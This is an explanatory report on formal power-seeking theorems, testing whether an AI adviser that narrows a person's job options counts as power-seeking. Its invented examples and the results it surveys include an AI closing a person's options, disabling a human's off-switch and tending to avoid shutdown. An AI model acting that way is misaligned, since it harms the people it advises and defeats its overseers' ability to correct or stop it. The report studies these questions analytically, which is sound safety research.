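# Does an AI that narrows a person's options count as seeking power? What the formal theorems say

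## The question, and the theorems behind it

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that act to collect reward. They give conditions under which, for most goals an agent could have, it does best by keeping many futures within reach. AI safety researchers developed them to make an older, informal argument rigorous. Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) had argued that agents with very different final goals would tend to want the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best known of the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS published the finished version in 2021.

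In these results, an agent's power always means what it can achieve for itself. Control over someone else seems different, and an AI that gives advice could have a good deal of it.

A person is about to take one of three jobs, A, B or C. An AI adviser recommends one of them. Before the person chooses, the adviser can also close two of the jobs, for instance by letting their application deadlines pass. The adviser earns a reward of 1 if the person ends up in the recommended job and 0 if not. With probability ε, the compliance rate, the person takes the recommended job. Otherwise the person follows their own goal. The adviser does not know which job the person wants, so it treats all three as equally likely.

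With all three jobs open, the recommendation can come true in two ways: the person complies, or the person does not comply but happened to want that job anyway. The adviser's match rate is therefore

ε + (1 − ε)/3

which comes to 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 at a compliance rate of 0.4. If the adviser closes the two jobs it did not recommend, the match rate is 1 at any compliance rate, because there is nothing else left to take. Closing jobs gains the adviser (2/3)(1 − ε), or 0.4 in this case. With a perfectly obedient person the gain is nil, and with a person who never listens it is 2/3, so the incentive is strongest exactly where the advice has least effect. (The jobs are an invented case. Calculations with them are arithmetic, not findings from the literature.)

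A party's option set is the set of outcomes it can bring about by its own choices. In the example, the adviser cut the person's option set from three jobs to one. This report uses "narrowing" for any action by the AI that removes outcomes from the person's option set. A reward for being right is enough to make the adviser do this, even if it has no wish to dominate anyone. Many people would still call the result power over the person, but whether it counts as power-seeking under the theorems depends on some exact definitions.

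### Agents, goals and value

The theorems apply to Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward). An MDP has a finite list of states the world can be in, a list of actions, and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state.

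A reward function assigns a number to each state and, in the theorems, represents the agent's goal. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so an agent cares about little beyond the next step when γ is near 0 and becomes more patient as γ approaches 1. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward it collects. The optimal value of a state s, written V_R(s, γ), is the largest discounted total that any policy could collect from s under the reward function R.

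Turner and colleagues begin with an MDP that has no reward function. This lets them hold the world fixed, vary the goal, and ask which course of action is best for each goal.

Without an adviser, a single agent chooses among the three jobs. There is a start state and one state for each job, and the agent stays permanently in whichever job it takes. If A, B and C give rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the best policy takes C. The discount weights for the steps after the first are 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, which sum to 9, so C is worth 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, plus any reward from the start state.

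### Options as patterns of visits

Turner and colleagues make the everyday idea of an option precise by defining it as a visit distribution, which is the discounted number of visits the agent makes to each state if it follows a given policy. In the job example, with γ at 0.9, the policy "take A" yields one visit to the start state, nine discounted visits to A, and none to B or C. The other two policies yield the same pattern with B or C in place of A. The start state therefore offers three visit distributions, and a state in which only A is left offers one.

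Under this definition, an option is a whole course of the future, so two buttons that lead to the same future count as one option. The definition also makes a policy's value easy to write as the sum of each state's discounted visits times that state's reward.

Some visit distributions are never the unique best for any reward function at any discount rate. If an agent can stay in either of two rooms, moving back and forth between them can at best tie with staying in the better one. Turner and colleagues call such distributions dominated and can leave them out of their theorems. In the theorems' sense, an agent gains nothing from an option that is not uniquely best for any goal.

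### POWER

Philosophers disagree about what power is. Turner and colleagues take up one prominent answer, that it is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value for R measures how well an agent could achieve the goal R, so the average of the optimal value over many reward functions should measure how well it could achieve a range of them. After two corrections this average becomes the quantity they write in capitals:

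POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over R of [ V_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

The average is over a chosen probability distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next, so it doesn't reflect control over the future. The later steps have a total weight of γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient and γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ cancels that weight, so the result is on the scale of reward per step and stays finite.

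Suppose now that each state's reward is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, so that nobody knows anything about the goal in advance. An agent chooses among k outcomes, each of which lasts for good once it is chosen. For any given reward function its optimal value is R(s) plus γ/(1 − γ) times the best of the k rewards. Subtract R(s), multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, and only the best of the k rewards is left. POWER is then the expected maximum of k uniform draws. The chance that all k of them fall below x is x^k, so the maximum has the density k·x^(k−1), and its mean is

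∫ x · k·x^(k−1) dx, taken from 0 to 1, which equals k/(k + 1).

An agent with one lasting outcome in reach has POWER 1/2, with two outcomes 2/3, and with three outcomes 3/4. Turner and colleagues report the same figures for their own small environments. These values don't depend on the discount rate. For example, with the three jobs and γ at 0.9, the average optimal value of the start state is 0.5 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.25, and subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 9 gives 0.75. Each further outcome adds less than the one before it. The second adds 1/6, the third 1/12, and the fourth 1/20.

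An outcome adds more to POWER if the agent can remain in it. In Turner and colleagues' running example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room has two places, so the rooms are equal by a simple count of reachable states. The agent can remain in either place on the right as long as it likes, but on the left it can remain in only one and has to leave the other after a single step. With uniform rewards, the POWER of the shutdown state is 1/2 and that of a place on the right is 2/3. The POWER of the place on the left where the agent can stay is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

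POWER measures the value of being able to choose a policy once the goal is known. The formula takes the value of the best policy for each reward function, then averages those values. If the agent had to choose one policy before learning its goal, every job would have the same expected reward of 1/2, and having three jobs open would be worth no more than having one.

It also assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge can give odd results. Some policy available to you picks the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they replace the best policy with the best one the agent knows of. Their example has five final states, two of which can each be reached only by finding one particular action among an astronomically large number. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random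 gets the average reward, 1/2. An agent that has found three of the final states gets the expected best of three draws, 3/4, and one that knows the whole environment gets the expected best of five, 5/6. An agent can therefore gain power in this adjusted sense by learning, even if the world around it doesn't change.

Finally, small, reversible changes barely affect POWER. Turner and colleagues show that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. If the closed jobs could reopen at the next step, an agent with γ = 0.99 would lose at most 0.01 POWER, so the drop from 3/4 to 1/2 requires the jobs to stay closed.

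### Power-seeking actions

Definition 5.6 of the paper uses this measure of states to compare actions. At a given state, action a seeks more POWER than action a′ when the expected POWER of the next state is at least as great after a as after a′.

An action counts as power-seeking only relative to a specified alternative. Because the inequality is not strict, two actions that lead to equal POWER each count as seeking more than the other. This causes no problems in the proofs, but it calls for care when applying the label to a case. The agent's motives are also irrelevant, so an action that leads to a high-POWER state counts the same whether the agent planned to reach that state or reached it by accident.

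Suppose the agent choosing a job could first close every job but A. With uniform rewards, leaving all three jobs open leads to POWER 3/4 and closing two leads to POWER 1/2, so leaving them open is the power-seeking action relative to closing them. The definition matches ordinary language when an agent narrows its own choices.

### What "most" means

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If every reward function in the distribution rewards only shutdown, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. It would therefore be false to claim that some states have more POWER than others regardless of the distribution. Turner and colleagues prove a subtler result, stated in terms of permutations.

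Permuting a reward function keeps its numbers but rearranges them among the states. For example, the rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to jobs A, B and C in six ways. Job A gets the 10 in two of them, and B or C gets it in the other four. The set of all these rearrangements is the reward function's orbit. A probability distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, defined in the same way.

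An inequality holds for "most" reward functions, in the sense of Definition 6.5, when in every orbit it strictly holds for at least as many members as it strictly fails for, with ties counting for neither side. This is weaker than the everyday "most" because an even split passes, but it is also far stronger because each orbit must meet the condition separately. Whatever goal someone starts from, at least half of its rearrangements must satisfy the inequality, counting ties as satisfying it. If rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, as in the uniform case above, rearranging the states changes nothing, so the orbit has a single member and the inequality holds outright.

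The count gives every rearrangement equal weight, though a designer is surely more likely to specify some than others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and critics have emphasized it more.

### The main results

Turner and colleagues compare two states by asking whether the options of one contain a copy of the options of the other. The set F(s) of visit distributions contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping certain pairs of states, and leaving all the others in place, turns every member of F(s′) into a member of F(s). The copy can involve different states as long as they are arranged in the same way.

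By Proposition 6.6, if F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated options of s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions of reward functions, at every discount rate γ. If s also has non-dominated options beyond the copy, then it is false, for every γ strictly between 0 and 1, that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most distributions. A place in the right-hand room meets both conditions when compared with the staying place on the left, because the agent can do everything there that it could do on the left and can also settle in the second spot.

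The proof pairs each reward distribution under which the state with fewer options has more POWER with one that reverses the ranking. It forms the partner by swapping the smaller set of options with its copy inside the larger set, so that the rewards that favoured the smaller set now fall on the copy. Different distributions have different partners, so the exceptions can never outnumber the distributions that favour the state with more options. Turner and colleagues stress that this tendency comes from symmetries in the environment, not from any human-like drive in the agent.

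Proposition 6.9 compares two actions, a and a′, at a state s. It has two parts with different conditions, but both assume that the options available after taking a contain a copy of those available after taking a′.

If the agent cannot get back to s after taking a′, then for most distributions a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′. If the states beyond a and a′ can be reached from s only through those two actions or their exact equivalents, then for most distributions a is also at least as likely as a′ to be optimal for the agent's goal. Both conditions hold in the two-room example, so going right tends both to seek POWER and to be optimal, compared with going left. The same is true of going left compared with shutting down. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the model compactly and sets out this ranking of the three moves. The ranking holds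 pair by pair, so the rearrangements for which left beats shutdown need not be the ones for which right beats left.

One condition can hold without the other, even in ordinary cases. Suppose the agent who picks a job has four first moves: leave all three jobs open, or close all but A, all but B, or all but C. If we compare leaving them open with closing all but A, the half about POWER applies because the agent can't reopen the closed jobs. But the agent could also reach job B through a different first move, closing all but B, so the condition for the half about optimality fails. The conclusion about optimality could still be true, since the conditions are sufficient and not necessary, but Proposition 6.9 doesn't prove it here.

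Exact copies are hard to find in large environments. Theorem 6.13 requires less for agents that do not discount future reward and care only about their average reward in the long run. It uses only recurrent state distributions, which are the shares of time that the agent spends in each state over an unlimited future. An agent that takes job A and keeps it spends all its time in A in the long run, and the steps before that do not affect its average reward.

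Let D and D′ be two sets of such long-run patterns, both attainable from the same state. Suppose that D contains a copy of D′, and that the patterns in D and D′ share no states with any other non-dominated pattern the agent could attain. Then for most distributions of reward functions, the best long-run pattern is at least as likely to lie in D as in D′. If D also contains non-dominated patterns outside the copy, the reverse claim is false.

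In the jobs example, the first set contains B and C, and the second contains A. Swapping A with B shows that the first set contains a copy of the second, so agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up in job A. In four of the six ways to assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to the jobs, the agent ends up in B or C. By the same reasoning, agents also tend not to end up in B, or in C. These results are consistent, even though every agent must end up in some job, because each result compares one job with the other two together.

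The paper became well known for the version of this result in which the shutdown state takes the place of job A. The agent can never leave the shutdown state, so that state provides only one long-run pattern. In most environments of interest, the agent has many others available if it keeps running, so for most reward functions an agent that maximises average reward avoids being switched off. Turner and colleagues caution that the theorem covers where such agents end up, not which steps they take to get there. It translates directly into a statement about actions only when each action leads to its own separate set of long-run patterns.

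### Gaining POWER and being optimal

Much confusion about the theorems comes from merging the claim that an action leads to more POWER with the claim that the action is optimal for most reward functions. The paper's title suggests that both claims are true of the same actions, and often they are.

In one example about careers, the option with more POWER is also the best choice for most reward functions. Turner, who posts on the forum LessWrong as TurnTrout, wrote there that Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy had found a subtle problem with his interpretation of an early version of the theorem. To rebuild the intuition, he asked readers to imagine choosing between college, which leads to either of two careers, and trade school, which leads to a third. If rewards are uniformly distributed and only the eventual career matters, college has POWER 2/3 and trade school has 1/2. College is also the best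 choice for 2/3 of reward functions, because the best of the three careers is one of the college two that often. The first 2/3 is an expected reward, while the second is a share of possible goals.

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues show that an action can lead to a state with more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal. In their example, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. The first state gives access to three long-run outcomes, and the second to only two of those three. For two-thirds of goals, the best outcome is one that both states can reach, and reaching it through the first state takes longer.

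A version of the job example shows the same thing. An agent can register with an agency that keeps A, B and C all available but takes a while, or go straight to an interview where only A and B are on offer. The agent earns nothing while it waits. Registering leads to more POWER, but an agent that wants A or B should go to the interview, and only an agent that wants C should register. Turner and colleagues explain that POWER depends on the mean optimal value, whereas the probability of being optimal behaves more like a median. A large gain for a few goals can raise the mean without making registering optimal for most goals.

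So showing that an action is optimal for an AI, given its reward, doesn't show that the action is power-seeking under Definition 5.6, or vice versa. In the opening example, closing two jobs raises the adviser's match rate whenever the compliance rate is below 1, so closing them is optimal under that particular reward function. Finding out whether it also raises the adviser's POWER takes a separate calculation.

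### Extensions

The theorems of 2019 to 2021 concern agents that act optimally in finite worlds they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues said that real tasks are rarely like that and trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expected the main conclusions to hold anyway. Later theorists have mostly built on their model. Thorstad, who surveys this line of work, counts only one theorem that does not use it, an earlier one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares.

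*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function or a training reward, and returns a probability for each outcome. A procedure is retargetable from a set of outcomes A to a set B if, whenever a parameter setting makes A more likely than B, a permutation of that setting makes B more likely than A. The first example is a simplified Pac-Man game with three endings: a cherry, an apple, and death by a ghost. If the endings are assigned utilities of 10, 5 and 0, an agent that picks the best ending chooses death under two of the six possible assignments and fruit under the other four.

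The result can also hold for procedures that don't optimise. One that picks an ending at random still lands on fruit more often than on death. A procedure that always picks death, whatever its parameters, cannot be retargeted, and the result fails for it.

Their Theorem 3.6 also quantifies "most". If n different permutations each turn settings that favour A into settings that favour B, and no two of them ever produce the same setting, then every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. For the first move in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five possible actions, n is 4 for a greedy reward-maximiser if A is "down" and B is any other action. If A is staying in the first room for a thousand steps and B is leaving it within that time, n is very large. It is roughly the number of screens that can appear only after leaving,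 divided by the number that can appear without leaving.

The learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room under the simple item-based rewards that Turner and Tadepalli consider, so no change to those rewards can retarget it to the rest of the level. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that is much better at exploring, probably can be retargeted. On this basis, Turner and Tadepalli explicitly speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and so will produce agents with stronger tendencies to seek power. In a May 2023 note on his explanatory post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner describes the 2022 work as more realistic in its treatment of reward functions.

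Theorem 3.6 is more general, but it does not involve POWER. It compares how often a procedure picks one set of outcomes with how often it picks another. The step from "picks the larger set" to "seeks power" relies on the idea that Pac-Man can act only while alive. The 2022 paper therefore extends the previous section's claim about what agents choose. For the other claim in that section, it keeps the earlier idea of power as high average optimal value.

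Developers try to shape an AI's goals through training rather than drawing them at random from all possible goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the tendency to seek power persists after training. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" belong to the set. When testers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

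Krakovna and Kramar then place a trained agent in a situation it has never met, with an action that shuts it down. Training never touched the rewards of states that the agent did not visit, so permuting those rewards leaves a goal inside the compatible set. Take a goal for which shutdown is best, and swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of some state to which the agent can keep returning. In this model the shutdown state pays only once, whereas a patient agent collects the other reward again and again. After the swap, shutdown is no longer optimal. With n states that can play this part, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, in the orbit-by-orbit sense and leaving ties aside: half of them for one such state, nine tenths for nine. (The resemblance to the formula k/(k + 1) is a coincidence. That one gives an expected reward and this one a share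 of goals.)

The result rests on many assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list themselves. The agent must learn a goal, and that goal must be drawn uniformly at random from the compatible set. States and actions must be finite, rewards must not be negative, and the discount rate must be high. The agent must also be unable to reach any training state from the new situation. The uniform draw matters most, because it allows a count of goals to be used to predict an agent's behavior.

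### Whose power

In all these results, one party chooses and everything else, including other people, is its environment. To write the job example as an MDP with the adviser as the agent, we include the adviser's recommendation and the set of open jobs in the state, and represent the person's choices as transition probabilities. The person's goal then appears only as noise in the results of the adviser's actions. If the adviser recommends A with every job open, and the compliance rate is 0.4, the next state is "person in A" with probability 0.6, "person in B" with probability 0.2 and "person in C" with probability 0.2. If the adviser first closes B and C, the probabilities are 1, 0 and 0.

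One could equally make the person the agent and treat the adviser as part of the environment. But a single MDP has only one agent, and the visit distributions, POWER and optimal actions are all defined for that agent. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent that reduced a human player's influence behaved like an adversary. They write that their own theory does not yet explain whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents.

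The adviser who closes off two jobs reduces the person's options, but the theorems, as usually applied, measure the adviser's power. It is not yet clear whether the person's loss affects that measure.

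## The view that the theorems do not count a person's lost options

On this view, the person's loss does not enter POWER at all. POWER is defined for one agent in one environment, and when the adviser is the agent, the person is part of the environment. If the adviser removes two of the person's three jobs, the adviser's POWER changes only to the extent that this affects what the adviser can achieve. It can fall, stay the same or rise, depending on how the person behaves.

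### How the person drops out of the model

When a person also acts in an MDP, a modeller gets the transition probabilities, T, by averaging over what the person might do:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(b | s, a) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here a is the adviser's action, b is the person's action, and s′ is the next state. The sum runs over every action the person could take, so b does not appear in the result. Visit distributions, optimal values and POWER all depend on T, and T represents the person only as a set of probabilities.

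An option the person would never use therefore has no effect on the adviser's POWER, because the probability that the person takes it is zero. Options the adviser itself would never use can still affect its POWER, which averages over the best it could do for each of many goals, including goals it will never have.

Suppose a machine replaces the person, taking the recommended job with probability ε and otherwise picking one of the open jobs at random. T stays the same, so the adviser's POWER stays the same in every state. Closing two of the person's jobs may deprive them of the career they wanted, but disabling two of the machine's three outputs hurts nobody. Since POWER is the same in both cases, it can't measure what the person lost.

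The definition can be applied to the person instead of the AI. Turner and colleagues introduce power by remarking that a physically restrained person has little of it, since restraint makes most goals harder to pursue. But to get that result from the formula, one has to compute the restrained person's POWER, which is a separate calculation from the POWER of whoever restrained them. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make the same complaint about impact penalties, a related safety technique. They write that these penalties measure what an AI's actions rule out from the AI's perspective, not what people are able to do.

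### Three cases

To calculate the adviser's POWER we need to fix the order of events. The adviser first leaves all three jobs open or closes two of them. It then recommends a job that is still open, and the person takes a job and keeps it. The adviser's possible goals attach a reward to each job the person could end up in, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The question is how much POWER the adviser has after its first move. (The figures below are again arithmetic on the invented example.)

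Suppose first that the person always complies (ε = 1). With three jobs open, the adviser can bring about any of three lasting outcomes by naming it, so its POWER is 3/4. With one job open, it can bring about only one, and its POWER is 1/2. Closing two of the jobs therefore lowers the adviser's POWER by 1/4, and under Definition 5.6 leaving them open is the power-seeking action. Turner and colleagues make a similar argument about a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase would strictly reduce the robot's options, so they expect optimal policies to tend not to break it straight away. An obedient person's open jobs likewise give the adviser more options.

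A fully independent person (ε = 0) ignores the recommendation. With three jobs open, each job has a one-in-three chance of being chosen whatever the adviser recommends, so the adviser can expect the average of the three rewards, which has a mean of 1/2. With one job open, the adviser gets that job's reward, which also has a mean of 1/2. The two moves lead to equal POWER, so each counts as power-seeking relative to the other, and the label does not distinguish them. But with only one job open, the person gets the job they wanted one time in three instead of every time.

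In the last case, the person would follow any career advice the adviser gave, but they have an off-switch and intend to use it before the adviser gives any. Shutdown leads to one lasting outcome that the adviser cannot influence, so the adviser's POWER is 1/2. If the adviser disables the switch, it can again choose among three outcomes, and its POWER rises to 3/4. Disabling the switch narrows the person's options by removing shutdown, and here the definition does count it as power-seeking.

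The adviser's gain from disabling the switch depends on how likely the person is to use it. If that probability is q, the adviser's POWER with the switch in place is q/2 + 3(1 − q)/4, so disabling the switch adds q/4. The gain is 0.25 for a switch the person would certainly use, 0.025 for one they would use one time in ten, and zero for one they would never use. A person might care a good deal about losing even a switch they would never use, since having it would let them change their mind later, but the model includes only the probability that they use it.

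A defender of this view can therefore accept that narrowing a person's options is sometimes power-seeking. Removing the off-switch counts as power-seeking because the switch blocked the adviser from outcomes it might want. If the switch had instead blocked the person from outcomes that made no difference to the adviser, removing it would have left POWER unchanged.

### Between obedience and independence

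Most people take some advice and ignore the rest. With all jobs open, suppose the adviser recommends the job that its goal rewards most. With probability ε the person complies and the adviser gets the highest of the three rewards. Otherwise the person follows their own goal, which is equally likely to be any of the three jobs, and the adviser gets the average reward. For a given goal its expected reward is therefore

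ε · (highest reward) + (1 − ε) · (average reward)

With uniform rewards, the highest of three averages 3/4 and the average of three has a mean of 1/2. So

POWER with the jobs open = 3ε/4 + (1 − ε)/2 = 1/2 + ε/4

while POWER with two jobs closed is 1/2 at every compliance rate. Closing jobs costs the adviser ε/4. If it earns its reward for a correct recommendation, as in the opening example, closing them also raises its match rate by 2(1 − ε)/3.

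| Compliance rate ε | POWER, jobs open | POWER, two closed | POWER lost by closing | Match rate gained by closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The two right-hand columns move in opposite directions. The more often people follow the adviser's advice, the more POWER it loses by closing jobs and the less reason it has to close them. If people always follow the advice, the adviser has no reason to close any jobs; if they always ignore it, the adviser has the strongest reason to close them and loses no POWER by doing so. Closing jobs never increases the adviser's POWER, so checking only for gains in POWER would not detect it at any compliance rate, including those where the adviser is most likely to narrow the person's choice.

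### Using control without gaining it

This result does not depend on the peculiar reward for matching. Suppose instead that the adviser's reward depends only on which job the person ends up in, with 0.2 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.9 for C. At a compliance rate of 0.4, recommending C with all jobs open has an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.53, or about 0.68, while closing A and B gives 0.9.

For any goal of this sort, closing all but the favourite job gains the adviser (1 − ε) × (highest reward − average reward) over leaving all three open. If the compliance rate is below 1, this gain is positive unless all three rewards are equal, which has probability zero when rewards are uniform. So closing two jobs is optimal for almost every goal the adviser could have. Keeping A is best for a third of goals, B for a third and C for a third. Yet leaving all three open leads to the most POWER, or ties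 for it when ε is 0.

In the previous section, a detour through an agency gave an agent more POWER but was optimal for only a third of its goals. In this example, the move with more POWER is optimal for almost none of the agent's goals.

This is surprising because the theorems are famous for linking what most goals favour with what brings power. It happens because the adviser learns its goal before the first move, whereas POWER after that move measures how well it could do if it were then given a goal at random. An adviser that has closed every job but C would do badly if the new goal favoured A, but C is best for the goal it already has. Turner and colleagues use money as an everyday example of power because it helps with so many goals. Closing the jobs is like spending money, since the adviser gives up flexibility it doesn't need in exchange for a result it wants. It uses its control over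 the person without gaining any more.

The adviser gained that control earlier, when it became able to close jobs. An adviser that can only recommend has POWER 1/2 + ε/4. If it then gets access to the system that handles applications, it can guarantee whichever job is best for its goal, and its POWER rises to 3/4, provided it is patient enough for the extra step not to matter. The gain is (1 − ε)/4, which is 0.15 at a compliance rate of 0.4 and 0.25 with a person who never listens. Under the definition, acquiring the means to narrow someone's options is therefore power-seeking, and more so the less often the person complies.

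That is probably the best reply available within the formal theory, and it limits how much the view can claim, because POWER does reflect some kinds of control over people. But access would raise the adviser's POWER by exactly the same amount if the random machine took the person's place, so POWER is still measuring what the adviser can reach.

Someone could also object to the choice of reward distribution. Closing jobs never raises POWER in these calculations because the distribution treats the three jobs alike. The definition permits other distributions, including one that puts all its weight on the adviser's actual goal. With the rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, closing all but C would then raise POWER from 0.68 to 0.9, so it would count as seeking power. But POWER would measure only how well the adviser can do at one goal, rather than its ability to achieve a range of goals, and any effective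 step towards that goal would tend to count as seeking power.

### Where the copying condition fails

Proposition 6.9 applies only if the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after the other, with some states swapped. This condition holds for an obedient person, who spends the rest of the time in A whether the adviser leaves the jobs open and recommends A or closes B and C.

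Below full compliance, there is no such copy. At a compliance rate of 0.4, recommending A with all jobs open splits the person's expected time among A, B and C in the proportions 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Closing B and C gives 1, 0 and 0. A swap can move these numbers between jobs but can't change them, so it can't turn either list into the other. Turner and colleagues foresaw this kind of difficulty. They noted that irregular randomness in an environment can make the similarity requirement of their Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy, and hoped that later work would handle sets of futures that are "almost similar".

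Both the proof and its conclusion fail. Suppose the distribution puts all its weight on a goal that gives 10 to one job, 9 to another and 0 to the third. At a compliance rate of 0.4, POWER with the jobs open is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6.33, or 7.8, however the rewards are arranged. If the adviser closes all but A, its POWER is A's reward, which is 10 or 9 in four of the six arrangements. For this goal, closing jobs leads to more POWER in most arrangements. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0 instead, POWER with the jobs open is 7, and leaving them open gives more POWER in four of the six. Since a claim about "most" goals must hold for every such family of arrangements, neither action leads to more POWER for most goals. At any compliance rate below 1, a high enough reward for the second job produces the same reversal.

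If a person sometimes ignores advice, neither narrowing their options nor leaving them open counts as power-seeking under the theorems. The ε/4 loss from closing jobs comes from a direct calculation with a particular distribution.

In the theorems, reward functions assign numbers to states. The reward for a correct recommendation depends on what the adviser recommended, so each final state has to be a pair of a recommendation and a job, not just "person in A". The match reward is 1 for three of the nine possible pairs and 0 for the other six.

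Adding the recommendation to the state also changes the adviser's POWER, because its possible goals now include goals about its own advice. If each pair of recommendation and job gets an independent uniform reward, leaving the jobs open gives POWER of about 0.64 even when the person never listens, up from 1/2. Closing two jobs still gives 1/2, since only one pair remains, but only because the adviser can recommend only open jobs. If it could close B and C and still recommend any of the three, it could choose among three pairs, each guaranteed to result, and its POWER would be 3/4. Closing jobs would then be power-seeking at every compliance rate below 1.

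This exception shows that the theorems can count narrowing even when no off-switch is involved, depending in part on what the modeller includes in the state. They still do not count the person's loss. The adviser gains POWER because its own recommendations have become outcomes that it might care about, and because removing the person's choice makes those outcomes certain.

### What Turner and colleagues say about other agents

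The paper gives some support to this view. Its abstract describes the theorems as being about power "over the environment". Its introduction mentions the worry that power-seeking agents might gain power over humans, but no theorem concerns a second agent. Turner and colleagues write in their discussion that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

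In the same discussion, Turner and colleagues make the bolder conjecture that very patient agents acting optimally will usually gather resources for themselves and leave everyone else in their environment worse off.

These statements are compatible, because the conjecture also assumes that AIs and people compete for limited resources, which the theorems leave out. Turner (2022) argues in his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that if designers give agents the wrong objectives, the agents will compete with people and take resources from them, since "there are only so many resources to go around". When two parties need the same limited resource, one party's gain is the other's loss, so a theorem about the AI's gains becomes evidence about people's losses. The same is true of deactivation, because either the person can switch the AI off or the AI can prevent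 it.

In the job example, the adviser doesn't gain the jobs that are closed to the person. If the person is obedient, both of them end up with fewer outcomes to choose from. The conjecture could therefore be correct and still not cover this case.

Turner's thesis also illustrates the alignment problem with a future in which thousands of narrow systems compete for people's attention and resources, much as advertising systems do now, until people can no longer remove them and have effectively lost control. An adviser that narrows people's choices would fit this scenario, but the thesis does not derive the scenario from the theorems.

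Stavrianos, who worked on the multi-agent case under Turner's mentorship, describes the same gap. The single-agent results formalised power, but nobody had a clear way to formalise the intuition that sufficiently advanced agents would fight over resources. Theorists have since proposed two-player versions of POWER.

Turner and colleagues cite work on a different quantity, empowerment, as evidence that disempowering people is harmful. Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much a party's actions can influence later states. The adversarial game-playing agent mentioned in the previous section minimised the human player's empowerment. They also cite agents that maximised it and were helpful. In both cases, the researchers calculated empowerment from the human's actions.

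### "Power to" and "power over"

An obvious reply is that controlling someone is power, whatever POWER measures. Most people would say an adviser has power over you if it can decide which job you take by removing the other options. On this view, the calculation shows only that "power" has a narrower meaning in the theorems than in ordinary use.

Political theorists have long distinguished the ability to do things ("power to") from control over other people ("power over"). In the best-known formal account of "power over", the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), one party, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic that would have gone straight ahead has power over the drivers, but someone who stands on a street corner and commands drivers to keep to the right does not,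 because they would have kept to the right anyway.

Dahl measures A's power over B as the difference between two probabilities, M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way if A acts and p₂ is the probability that B does so if A does not. In one of his examples, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the threat of failing the course raises this to 99%, the teacher's power over the student's holiday reading is 0.98.

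The formula is easy to apply to the adviser, although Dahl confined his definition to relations among people. Without advice, the person takes job A with probability 1/3. Recommending A raises this to ε + (1 − ε)/3, where ε is the compliance rate, so the power of the advice is 2ε/3. If the adviser then closes B and C, the probability rises to 1, so the power of closing them is 2(1 − ε)/3. When ε = 0.4, the power of the advice is about 0.27 and the power of closing the other options is 0.40.

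The second expression equals the adviser's gain in match rate, so in this example Dahl's measure of power over the person equals the adviser's incentive to narrow their options. The two expressions add up to 2/3 at every compliance rate, so the less influence the advice has, the more closing the jobs adds. By contrast, closing jobs lowers POWER or leaves it unchanged.

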